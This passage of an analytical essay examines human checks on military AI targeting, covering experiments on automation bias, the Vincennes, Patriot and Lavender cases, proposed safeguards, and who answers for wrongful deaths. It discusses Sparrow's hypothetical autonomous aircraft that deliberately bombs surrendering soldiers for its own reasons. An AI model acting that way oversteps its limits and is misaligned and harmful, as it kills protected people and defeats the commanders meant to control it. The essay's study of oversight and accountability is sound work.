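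Suppose an operator working alone is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree about whether an aircraft is civilian, the chance that the machine is right is

r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.95, this is about 83 per cent. The operator should usually trust the machine, but will still be wrong about one time in six. The figure is also below the 90 per cent threshold that applies when a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a rightful strike is good.

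However, the machine's accuracy of 0.95 applies to ordinary conditions. If faked signals reduce it to 0.6, the chance that the machine is right when it and the operator disagree falls to about 27 per cent. An operator who knows about the faked signals and follows the machine anyway is showing automation bias.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than they are. An operator may also suspect that the advice is wrong but have no time to check it, or be under orders to accept it. Training may help people who trust a machine too much, but it does little for an operator with twenty seconds for each target.

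### Experiments on deference

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each as their own country's or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

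Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But many participants had good reason to take advice, because even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they got only about 53 per cent of the aircraft right, hardly better than chance.

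*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. In the study, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as holding enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave a random opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

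When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online, and their decision about whether to kill 62 and 67 per cent of the time. Their accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. A humanlike appearance mattered little, since a plain machine that gave its opinion only in text still changed people's minds in 65 per cent of cases.

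Participants who deferred to the robot were initially less confident. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and the online participants on average rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to the robot made sense given that belief, but they had no evidence for it. An army could partly correct this mistake by telling operators the system's real error rate.

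Soldiers may behave differently. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, the estimated chance of following wrong advice from the AI was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

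The 8 and 18 per cent figures probably understate how readily people defer to the AI, because they include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they count this as algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the calculation seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed. It covers 1,592 civilian trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice.

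The comparison also does not prove that military training made the cadets more careful. They took the test three years after the civilians and had volunteered for it. They also knew more about AI and did much better in the practice rounds, though the statistical model adjusted for both.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes an experiment in Australia in which officer cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Fifty-four cadets watched clear footage and 27 watched blurred footage. Each of the 12 clips showed a person with a weapon or a harmless object, and the AI label was correct, incorrect or absent. The labels did not significantly affect whether the cadets shot the right people. The clips lasted about 20 seconds, which gave the cadets time to look for themselves,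 and many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The cadets could still make dangerous mistakes when they relied on their own eyes. In one set of clear clips, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the person carried a rifle, but 32 per cent when they carried an unusually shaped camera. By this estimate, most cadets would have shot the person with the camera, and correct labels did not measurably help.

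The largest of these military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. The law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises the results in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). According to the essay, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

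This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine over a person, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. A soldier can trust an analyst more than software and still trust both too much.

People defer to human advisers as well as to robots. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their judgment, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

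There is less evidence about senior officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more if it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, and an officer who favours checking a machine's advice may still not check it at the end of a long shift.

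Researchers can use experiments like these to learn what makes people more or less likely to defer, because they can change one thing at a time, but not to learn how often officers defer in war. Much of the advice in these experiments was wrong, whereas a system in service might be wrong once in fifty cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants in a laboratory may therefore be more alert than operators who have seen a system succeed for months. On the other hand, a real officer can consult colleagues and other sources, and knows that a mistake will kill somebody. The West Point experiment also could not measure omissions, such as failing to notice a danger because the system gave no alarm.

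### Vincennes, Patriot and Gaza

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for a fighter jet. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

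Kahn and colleagues treat the crew's error as algorithm aversion, since the crew rejected what the system correctly showed. Misreading seems a better description, because the crew do not appear to have distrusted Aegis. They expected an attack, and under stress they interpreted the data as showing one. Aegis gave the altitude as a number, so they had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The case is evidence against displays that show only raw data, because a frightened crew can misread correct figures.

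Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, after the system labelled them as incoming missiles. Three airmen died. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that normally relied on the automatic settings. Feldman and colleagues also count trust in the system among the causes. But a British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Since the designers had not found the system's weaknesses either, the crew had little reason to doubt it. Automation bias may have contributed, but so did the lack of time and knowledge, and nobody can tell from the outcome alone how much each mattered.

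The reports from Gaza concern far more decisions. The Gospel shows colour-coded estimates of civilian harm alongside its recommended targets, according to Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know*. Lavender reportedly scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant (Responsible Statecraft). +972 Magazine and Local Call published the first detailed account of Lavender in early April 2024, according to Sharma (2024), *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*.

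Israeli intelligence officers said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let staff adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. They described spending about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that it was a man. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, it marked about 3,700 of them by mistake. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per person would have taken about 206 hours. These figures are for people marked, not people attacked.

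Reported limits on civilian deaths also rose. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told the NZ Herald that the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a senior militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit in the Gaza war at about 15 civilians for a junior Hamas member, according to the same newspaper. The New York Times reported a limit of 20.

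The Israeli military has said +972 Magazine exaggerated the role of these tools. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, says analysts must examine each target independently, and maintains that its estimates of civilian harm follow the law of war. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Nobody outside the military can settle this dispute without the approval records.

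If the officers' account is right, automation bias only partly explains their approvals. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds because commanders have accepted a 10 per cent error rate is carrying out a policy. This could also explain why soldiers might be wary of AI in an experiment but still approve its lists in a war. A better display would not change such a policy, although it could show commanders its effects.

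### Remedies and the evidence for them

The West Point results give some support for training, but the amount and kind seem to matter. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge increases reliance on AI, a one-day introduction could do harm. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) recommends practical guidance and training to help people assess a system's output critically. Operators probably need to practise on cases where the system is wrong and the screen shows enough evidence for them to notice. The Patriot crew's training seems to have lacked such cases.

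**Forced delay** has limited support. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In Holbrook's own experiments, participants answered before the robot gave its view, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. Recording first answers is still useful because it lets an army see how often its officers change their minds and whether the changes are for the better. Delay helps most when people use it to get new information rather than to keep looking at the same screen.

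If one checker catches 60 per cent of wrong recommendations, adding a second who is equally accurate and works independently would in theory raise that to 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²). A second checker who sees the same screen and the first one's approval may add very little. At Minab, several reviews over the years left the old database entry in place. None of the experiments above tested two checkers on a target, but in Tossell's study, opposing advice swayed nearly all the cadets who had followed the original advice. This suggests that a dissenting view can undo deference, though it may also mean that people follow whatever they heard last. Tossell and colleagues therefore recommend presenting competing considerations together.

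Showing operators the software's uncertainty and evidence helps, but it can also lead them to approve more strikes. In the Israeli study, extra detail removed participants' reluctance to act on the software's information, which is an improvement only if the strikes deserved approval. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For the approaching aircraft, a useful screen would show information the operator can check: the civilian signal, a note that the enemy has faked such signals, and whether the aircraft's size, speed and route match a scheduled flight.

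Limits on targets per hour can give officers enough time to check each one, though they cannot ensure that the checks are done well. The case for them rests on arithmetic more than on experiments. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one officer can do six an hour, and checking 300 recommendations a day takes 50 hours of work. Shereshevsky also supports limits because targeting software can make a war much more destructive without anyone breaking the law. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. That changes if software finds 50 lawful targets in a day when analysts would find 100 in a year. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest stricter limits on civilian harm for strikes that use such software, or restricting those strikes to high-value targets.

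### What the remedies cost in speed

All of these remedies give up some of the speed that armies buy the systems for. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. They quote Admiral Cooper of US Central Command as saying that AI can reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may now move faster than people can authenticate it. But delay can also kill, because a gun that fires on the port once a minute can fire ten more shells during a ten-minute check.

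For most planned strikes, though, an army can add a human check and still prepare targets much faster than before. Suppose staff once needed five hours to prepare a target and software does it in one minute. With a 20-minute check, the process takes 21 minutes, about a fourteenth of the old time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, in a perfect world, AI would let people spend more time on choices such as how to comply with the law of war. An army that uses all the time it saves to attack more targets has chosen not to give people more time for those choices.

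The objection is much stronger for missile defence. When a ship has only seconds, a person watching the screen can do little checking, so the military should not count that person as a safeguard. The checking has to happen earlier. According to Feldman and colleagues, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission before each deployment of an Aegis ship and prepares packages of automatic behaviour for the captain to activate. Such a board could load airline schedules into the system, decide how the ship will treat a civilian signal on a known air route, and decide when the automatic mode must stay off.

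### Building a check that works

To find out what a human check achieves, a designer needs to know how many errors it catches. If software makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them are wrong, and people catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, then

wrongful strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

If 5 per cent of 1,000 strike recommendations are wrong and human checkers catch 40 per cent of the errors, 30 wrongful strikes remain. An army can estimate the catch rate in exercises by mixing in recommendations that it knows to be wrong, including some plausible ones. It should also count the good recommendations that checkers reject. The exercises should last a full shift, with errors as rare as they are in service, so that checkers are no more alert than they would be in a war.

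When time allows, operators should enter their own assessment before the system shows its answer. If the two disagree, the software should pause the strike until there is new evidence or another officer, who has seen neither answer, has examined the target. When the software lists options, it should never preselect one, and it should always include holding fire to look again.

The screen should directly show anything an operator would otherwise have to work out. An arrow and the word "climbing" would have been much harder to misread on the Vincennes than a series of altitudes. Colour codes should not replace the estimated range of civilian deaths, because a green symbol looks like permission to attack.

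The software should also record how long each approval takes. If recommendations arrive faster than the staff can check them, it should queue the rest without reducing the minimum checking time. The commander can then add staff or shorten the list. A commander who wants to shorten the check instead should first see how many more wrongful strikes to expect.

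## What commanders owe, and who answers for wrongful deaths

Even careful checks miss some errors, and some of those errors kill people. Armies usually hold commanders responsible for whatever their units do. When a machine has picked the target, whether that is fair depends on what the commander could have known and done.

### Duties before, during and after an attack

According to Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*, commanders have a legal duty to make sure their forces know the law of war, to prevent violations and, where necessary, to punish them. A weapon can't learn the law or fear a court martial, so a commander who uses one needs other ways to achieve what training and discipline achieve with soldiers.

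Before an attack, the commander has to know the weapon's limits. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, writes that a commander who cannot explain when, why and in what conditions a system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it". For example, a commander who sends a munition to search farmland for the guns shelling the port should know whether anyone has tested it on tractors at dusk. If nobody has, the commander can ask for a test or keep the munition away from farms at that hour. This information may be hard to get, because commanders answer for AI target recommendations from systems they did not build, as an article on the Australian Army's website The Cove points out.

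The commander also has to set the munition's limits on area, time and type of target. These limits may be the commander's only remaining influence once the munition is searching on its own.

During the attack, the commander has to stop the weapon if something is wrong. Devitt reports that the ICRC calls for effective supervision and timely deactivation. Filler calls stopping a weapon in mid-flight a "fantasy" and thinks control lies in the decision to activate it and the conditions set for its use. Each view is right about some weapons. A commander who learns that a school bus has broken down beside the guns may have time to stop a munition that circles for an hour, but cannot stop a shell that has been fired.

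After a wrongful death, the commander owes an investigation. The unit should not use the weapon again in the same conditions until investigators find the cause. Someone outside the unit should lead the investigation, because the commander's own order may have been the cause.

Commanders cannot do all this in person. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through negligence. The Navy removes her from command anyway, because her job included building a crew that could act responsibly without her.

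### Causal, moral, criminal and state responsibility

Suppose the munition mistakes a tractor for a gun and kills the farmer driving it. Many things are causally responsible for the death, including the training images, dust on the camera and the farmer's decision to plough that day, but being causally responsible does not by itself imply blame.

Moral responsibility requires more. In Devitt's summary, a person must have been free to decide, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and been able to foresee the consequences reasonably well. Moral responsibility also has a weaker form, being answerable, and a stronger form, being blameworthy. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation owes the family an explanation even if operating was the right choice, but deserves blame only for doing something wrong, such as ignoring a test result. Similarly, a commander can be answerable for the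 farmer's death without being blameworthy.

To hold someone criminally responsible, prosecutors must prove in court that this particular person committed a defined crime with the required state of mind. A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations.

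Confusing these kinds of responsibility causes two problems. A government may say that nobody committed a crime and conclude that it owes the farmer's family nothing. Or engineers may produce a complete record of how the munition reached its decision and think they have solved accountability. Such a record, which Filler calls traceability, can help investigators find the people responsible, but it doesn't make anyone answer for the death.

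### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not misidentified them. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the bombing would frighten others. Sparrow asks whom a court should try, and argues as follows:

1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death, especially each civilian death.
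2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. Such weapons therefore typically leave nobody who can fairly answer for the people they kill.
6. It is therefore wrong to use them.

Sparrow bases the first premise partly on respect. An army that holds nobody accountable for a death treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives never learn who was responsible or why the person died. The premise also has a practical basis, since prosecutors cannot enforce the rules of war if they have nobody to charge.

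If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate for blame, because an artillery officer answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it. The commander would be blamed for a decision they didn't make.

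Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a machine cannot suffer. A machine that could suffer would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would have no moral benefit. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but do not understand enough to bear responsibility for their choices.

Having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects the speed of battle and the jamming of radio links to push armies to remove that person. A similar problem arises when a fighter pilot fires at an icon because an AI system has marked it as hostile.

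Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that Sparrow's argument covers few machines, because the weapon must be independent enough to make its own choices yet unable to suffer. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that can go astray. The munition that kills the farmer belongs with these, since it made a recognition error and did not decide that farmers should die. AI agents that choose their own steps towards a goal come closer to Sparrow's aircraft.

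### Answering for a risk

The commander decides whether to launch, and therefore whether anyone in the valley faces the risk of a mistaken attack, but does not control which object the munition will attack. On this view, the commander is answerable for taking the risk, however the munition later behaves. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends on how large the risk was, what the evidence showed and what else could have stopped the guns. Wood (2024) similarly holds in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that there will almost always be people obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows.

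Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and sent them to kill. Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for those killings. People who give a dangerous task to someone unfit for it are responsible for the result, as when they let a learner drive alone.

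Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist in cases that don't involve autonomous weapons. In 1993, two ten-year-olds murdered James Bulger, a toddler, in England. Simpson and Müller argue that nobody was fully morally responsible if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen anything like it. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is in a different position from those parents, because the weapon is built to kill and the commander knows it will sometimes be wrong.

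Sparrow could answer that this makes the commander responsible only for the launch. The families of the soldiers who surrendered want someone to answer for the bombing itself, and "I took a small risk" may seem a poor reply. But an artillery officer can give only the same reply about a stray shell, and few people conclude that nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes. The third premise therefore seems false for the kinds of error a commander could foresee, though it is more plausible for behaviour that nobody had reason to expect.

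### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller also reject the first premise. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and they call the required degree of reliability its tolerance level. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge falls. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, since money spent strengthening it could have done more good elsewhere. A bridge meant to last 100 years has about a 28 per cent chance of meeting such a flood (1 − (299/300)¹⁰⁰), so a society that builds many bridges knowingly accepts some collapses.

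For other products, a single failure shows little. If regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, nobody can tell from one patient's hallucinations whether the drug meets that standard. The company is still responsible for selling something it knows can do harm, but it may not be blameworthy.

If an army permits an autonomous weapon one wrongful strike in 1,000 and finds four in its first 1,000, it should suspect the weapon, because one that met the standard would produce four or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The army can discover the problem only if it investigates and counts its mistakes. Simpson and Müller conclude that the main moral issue is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate it.

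Sparrow allows for accidents. He objects to weapons for which there is typically nobody to hold responsible, so a few blameless deaths do not refute him. The comparison with bridges is also limited, since the people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the farmer may gain nothing from the attack on the guns. Still, the analogy shows that a blameless death need not leave a gap in responsibility, because someone chose the permitted error rate and can be asked to justify it to the farmer's family.

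### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every act in war, but they think a volunteer could do so. Under their "blank check" proposal, a president or general would publicly accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding office. A ship's captain already accepts blame for officers' actions that he or she did not cause. The person who signs would take the praise as well as the blame, and lower-ranking soldiers could record whether they were willing to use the weapons. If nobody will sign, the army should not deploy the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using such weapons.

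If a commander agrees in advance to take responsibility for a machine's choices, Sparrow's objection that it would be unfair to hold them responsible no longer applies. But the agreement does not make the commander guilty. If a mother freely offers to go to prison for her son's crime, a court should still refuse. A commander who agreed in advance can fairly be removed from their post or required to face the families of the dead, but a criminal conviction should depend on what the commander knew and did.

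The signature also does little good unless the signer understands the risk. A president who signs for every autonomous weapon in the army will not know that one of them mistakes tractors for guns. The proposal would be more useful if it required a separate signature for each weapon and each set of conditions in which it would be used, from someone who has the authority to refuse and is involved closely enough to read the test results.

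### Sharing responsibility through institutions

Sparrow considers, one at a time, whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Schulzke answers in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that this responsibility belongs within the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among many people.

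In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Patrick Taylor Smith (2022) develops an institutional version of this idea. He separates the ways societies hold people responsible, such as criminal punishment, compensation, career damage and public disapproval. After a wrongful strike, the company that designed the weapon might pay the victims, the commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might face criminal penalties.

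Taylor Smith uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" to choose fair rules. People should imagine choosing the rules without knowing whether they will be a minister, a company director or a young lieutenant who has to decide whether to launch. They would reject rules that protected everyone senior to the lieutenant, because they might be the lieutenant, and rules that excused the lieutenant entirely, because they might be the director.

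Taylor Smith teaches military ethics at the US Naval Academy, where students learn that they must prevent atrocities. Defence consultants have shown him the simulations they use to test tactics. These simulations contained no civilians, yet they indirectly influence what equipment the military buys. An officer may therefore be given a weapon that is bad at sparing civilians because of decisions by people who never had to consider them.

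Taylor Smith's scheme covers a common kind of case, in which many people were each slightly careless but none did enough to deserve prison. Critics may say that it avoids the question of blame, since making a company pay does not show that anyone there did wrong. For the worst acts, such as bombing surrendering soldiers, people want a culprit as well as compensation. The scheme works only if a state adopts it before the deaths, because afterwards those with the most power will try to influence who pays.

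Together, the replies defeat Sparrow's argument as a case against all autonomous weapons. The argument remains strong against a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee even roughly, but commanders already have a reason not to use such a weapon, because they cannot judge whether it will attack lawfully.

### Command responsibility in law

Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his or her effective control. The commander must have known about the crimes, or "should have known" in the circumstances, and have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the failure must have caused the crimes. Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* points out that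 the Statute requires the crimes to be "a result" of the failure.

"Should have known" is a demanding standard for commanders. According to a study on the ICC's website, the conference that negotiated Additional Protocol I had abandoned the phrase, but even the earliest drafts of Article 28 included it. Civilian superiors, such as ministers, face a more lenient test. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, as quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*.

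This law suits human subordinates because it holds a commander responsible for someone else's crime. A munition that hits a tractor has no intentions, so it commits no crime. It also is not one of the "forces" in any ordinary sense, and nobody can punish it.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this to strict liability, which would convict people without proof of fault. They also propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators", so that people who knowingly rely on them in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely could be liable as accessories.

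The proposal rightly directs attention to people far from the launch, but it fits existing law poorly. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would argue that the idea of a "digital subordinate" does this. A procurement officer who bought the munition five years earlier also has no effective control over the attack. The test for accessories needs to specify what the weapon's risk should be compared with, because almost any weapon makes an unlawful death more likely than holding fire does, but one with a good recogniser may make it less likely than an unguided barrage would. It would be safer for states to create a new offence than for judges to extend the existing one.

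In many cases, prosecutors would not need to treat an autonomous weapon as a subordinate, because a commander who launches one has acted directly and a court can judge the launch itself. Article 28 fits decision-support systems better, because the analysts who approve the targets are human subordinates. If they knowingly approve unlawful strikes and their commander should have known, the ordinary rule of command responsibility applies.

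### Recklessness and negligence

The harder part is proving a guilty state of mind. Suppose three commanders each launch the munition over farmland and each kills a farmer.

- The first has read a test report which says that the munition often mistakes tractors for guns, and launches it during the harvest anyway. This commander is reckless, having known of a serious risk and taken it without good reason.
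- The second never opened the report. This commander is negligent, because a careful officer would have read it.
- The third read the report, had the valley searched for tractors and found none. The munition then attacked an irrigation pump, an error that had never occurred in tests. This commander seems to be neither reckless nor negligent.

Even the first commander might escape conviction at the ICC for attacking civilians, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and the commander was trying to hit guns. In the Galić case, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. Prosecutors would usually have to pursue negligence under national law, which may allow an army to punish neglect of duty.

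A commander who orders 1,000 launches can be practically certain that some will kill civilians by mistake, without being certain that any particular launch will. It is unclear whether a court would count this as knowledge.

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that human soldiers' honest mistakes leave the same accountability gap as autonomous weapons, because those mistakes are not war crimes either. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that comparing people with autonomous weapons is misleading, since armies mostly use AI in teams of people and machines. Heller is right that criminal law has never covered every wrongful death. But when a soldier makes a mistake, investigators can question the soldier. When the team includes software, they also have to find out who decided how the software would behave.

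### Blaming the nearest operator

The opposite danger is that an army finds someone to blame too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the system, or of those who built and bought it.

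If an analyst approves a target every 20 seconds and a strike kills a family, the record shows the analyst's name beside the approval. It may not show who decided that 20 seconds was enough, who cut the staff, or who accepted a target-recognition system that had never been tested in that town. Filler describes a "moral car wash" in which senior leaders can exploit this gap by claiming that they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes blame down to operators who had no practical ability to intervene.

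Before blaming an operator, investigators should ask whether a competent person with the same screen, training and time would probably have caught the error. If not, they should look at whoever set those conditions. An operator who had ten minutes, saw a clear warning that a building was a clinic and approved the strike anyway still deserves blame.

*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief, proposes treating every person, decision and technology involved in a use of force as a point where someone can apply accountability or fail to. In the analyst's case, the record would then include the staffing decision as well as the approval.

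### Refusing a more precise weapon

Filler argues that a commander who avoids AI altogether because of moral worries would not stay innocent by doing so. He draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "dirty hands", which holds that leaders sometimes have to do harm to prevent something worse and still bear a moral burden for it. If a carefully restricted AI-enabled weapon would be more precise, a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process accepts avoidable deaths in order to feel morally safe.

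A commander who will attack either way is choosing between two ways of killing, and should care how many civilians the untested machine and the older method are each likely to kill. One might object that killing with an untested machine is worse than letting people die by not using it, but that objection fails here because the older method also kills.

A better objection is that Filler describes the AI option as "more precise" but also "less proven", and the less proven a weapon is, the less anyone knows about its precision. Suppose the old method would kill three civilians on average, while the new weapon would kill one if its test results hold in this valley and 15 if they do not. The new weapon has the lower expected toll only if the chance that the results hold is above about 86 per cent, so a commander with less confidence than that does better to refuse it. Filler says elsewhere in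 the chapter that a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands.

The comparison also leaves out the option of holding fire. If neither weapon is good enough, the commander may be able to wait for better evidence or not fire at all. If every choice leaves a commander with "dirty hands", the phrase no longer distinguishes someone who chose carefully from someone who did not. It would be more accurate to say that a commander who refuses a new weapon owes the same explanation as one who uses it. Distrust of computers would not be a good enough reason to refuse, but the fact that nobody has tested the weapon in villages might be.

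### A strike based on an old record

At Minab, American forces reportedly struck a school that a database still listed as a military site. The old entry, the software that recommended the target and the missile all contributed, but moral responsibility depends on what people knew. A missile crew with no reason to doubt the target may have done nothing blameworthy. Nor may the analyst who noticed the school years earlier, unless there was an obvious way to correct the database. If reports that senior officials ignored warnings about old intelligence are right, those officials are much more to blame.

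Criminal guilt is harder to establish. An official who believed that the building was a barracks did not intend to attack a school, so a prosecutor might have to rely on recklessness, which not every court accepts as a basis for guilt. The United States could be responsible as a state even if no court convicted anyone. Orenstein argues that the law of war demands taking the strike seriously to learn from it, reform and prevent the next failure.

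Nobody has yet answered for the deaths at Minab. The obstacles are that many people contributed to the strike and that the Pentagon has not published its findings. More human involvement would not necessarily have removed either obstacle. Sparrow's responsibility gap does not explain the lack of accountability, because no public account of the strike describes a weapon making an autonomous choice.

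### Logs, names, limits and a working stop

Logs should cover decisions made long before an attack as well as the operator's final approval, because recording only that approval would make the moral crumple zone worse. Filler wants tamper-resistant records that attribute accepted risks, design trade-offs and shortcuts to identifiable people. For the munition, the log should show who approved it without tests on tractors, who set the staffing and who chose the minimum time for each check. An office outside the chain of command should hold a copy, so that a commander under investigation cannot edit it.

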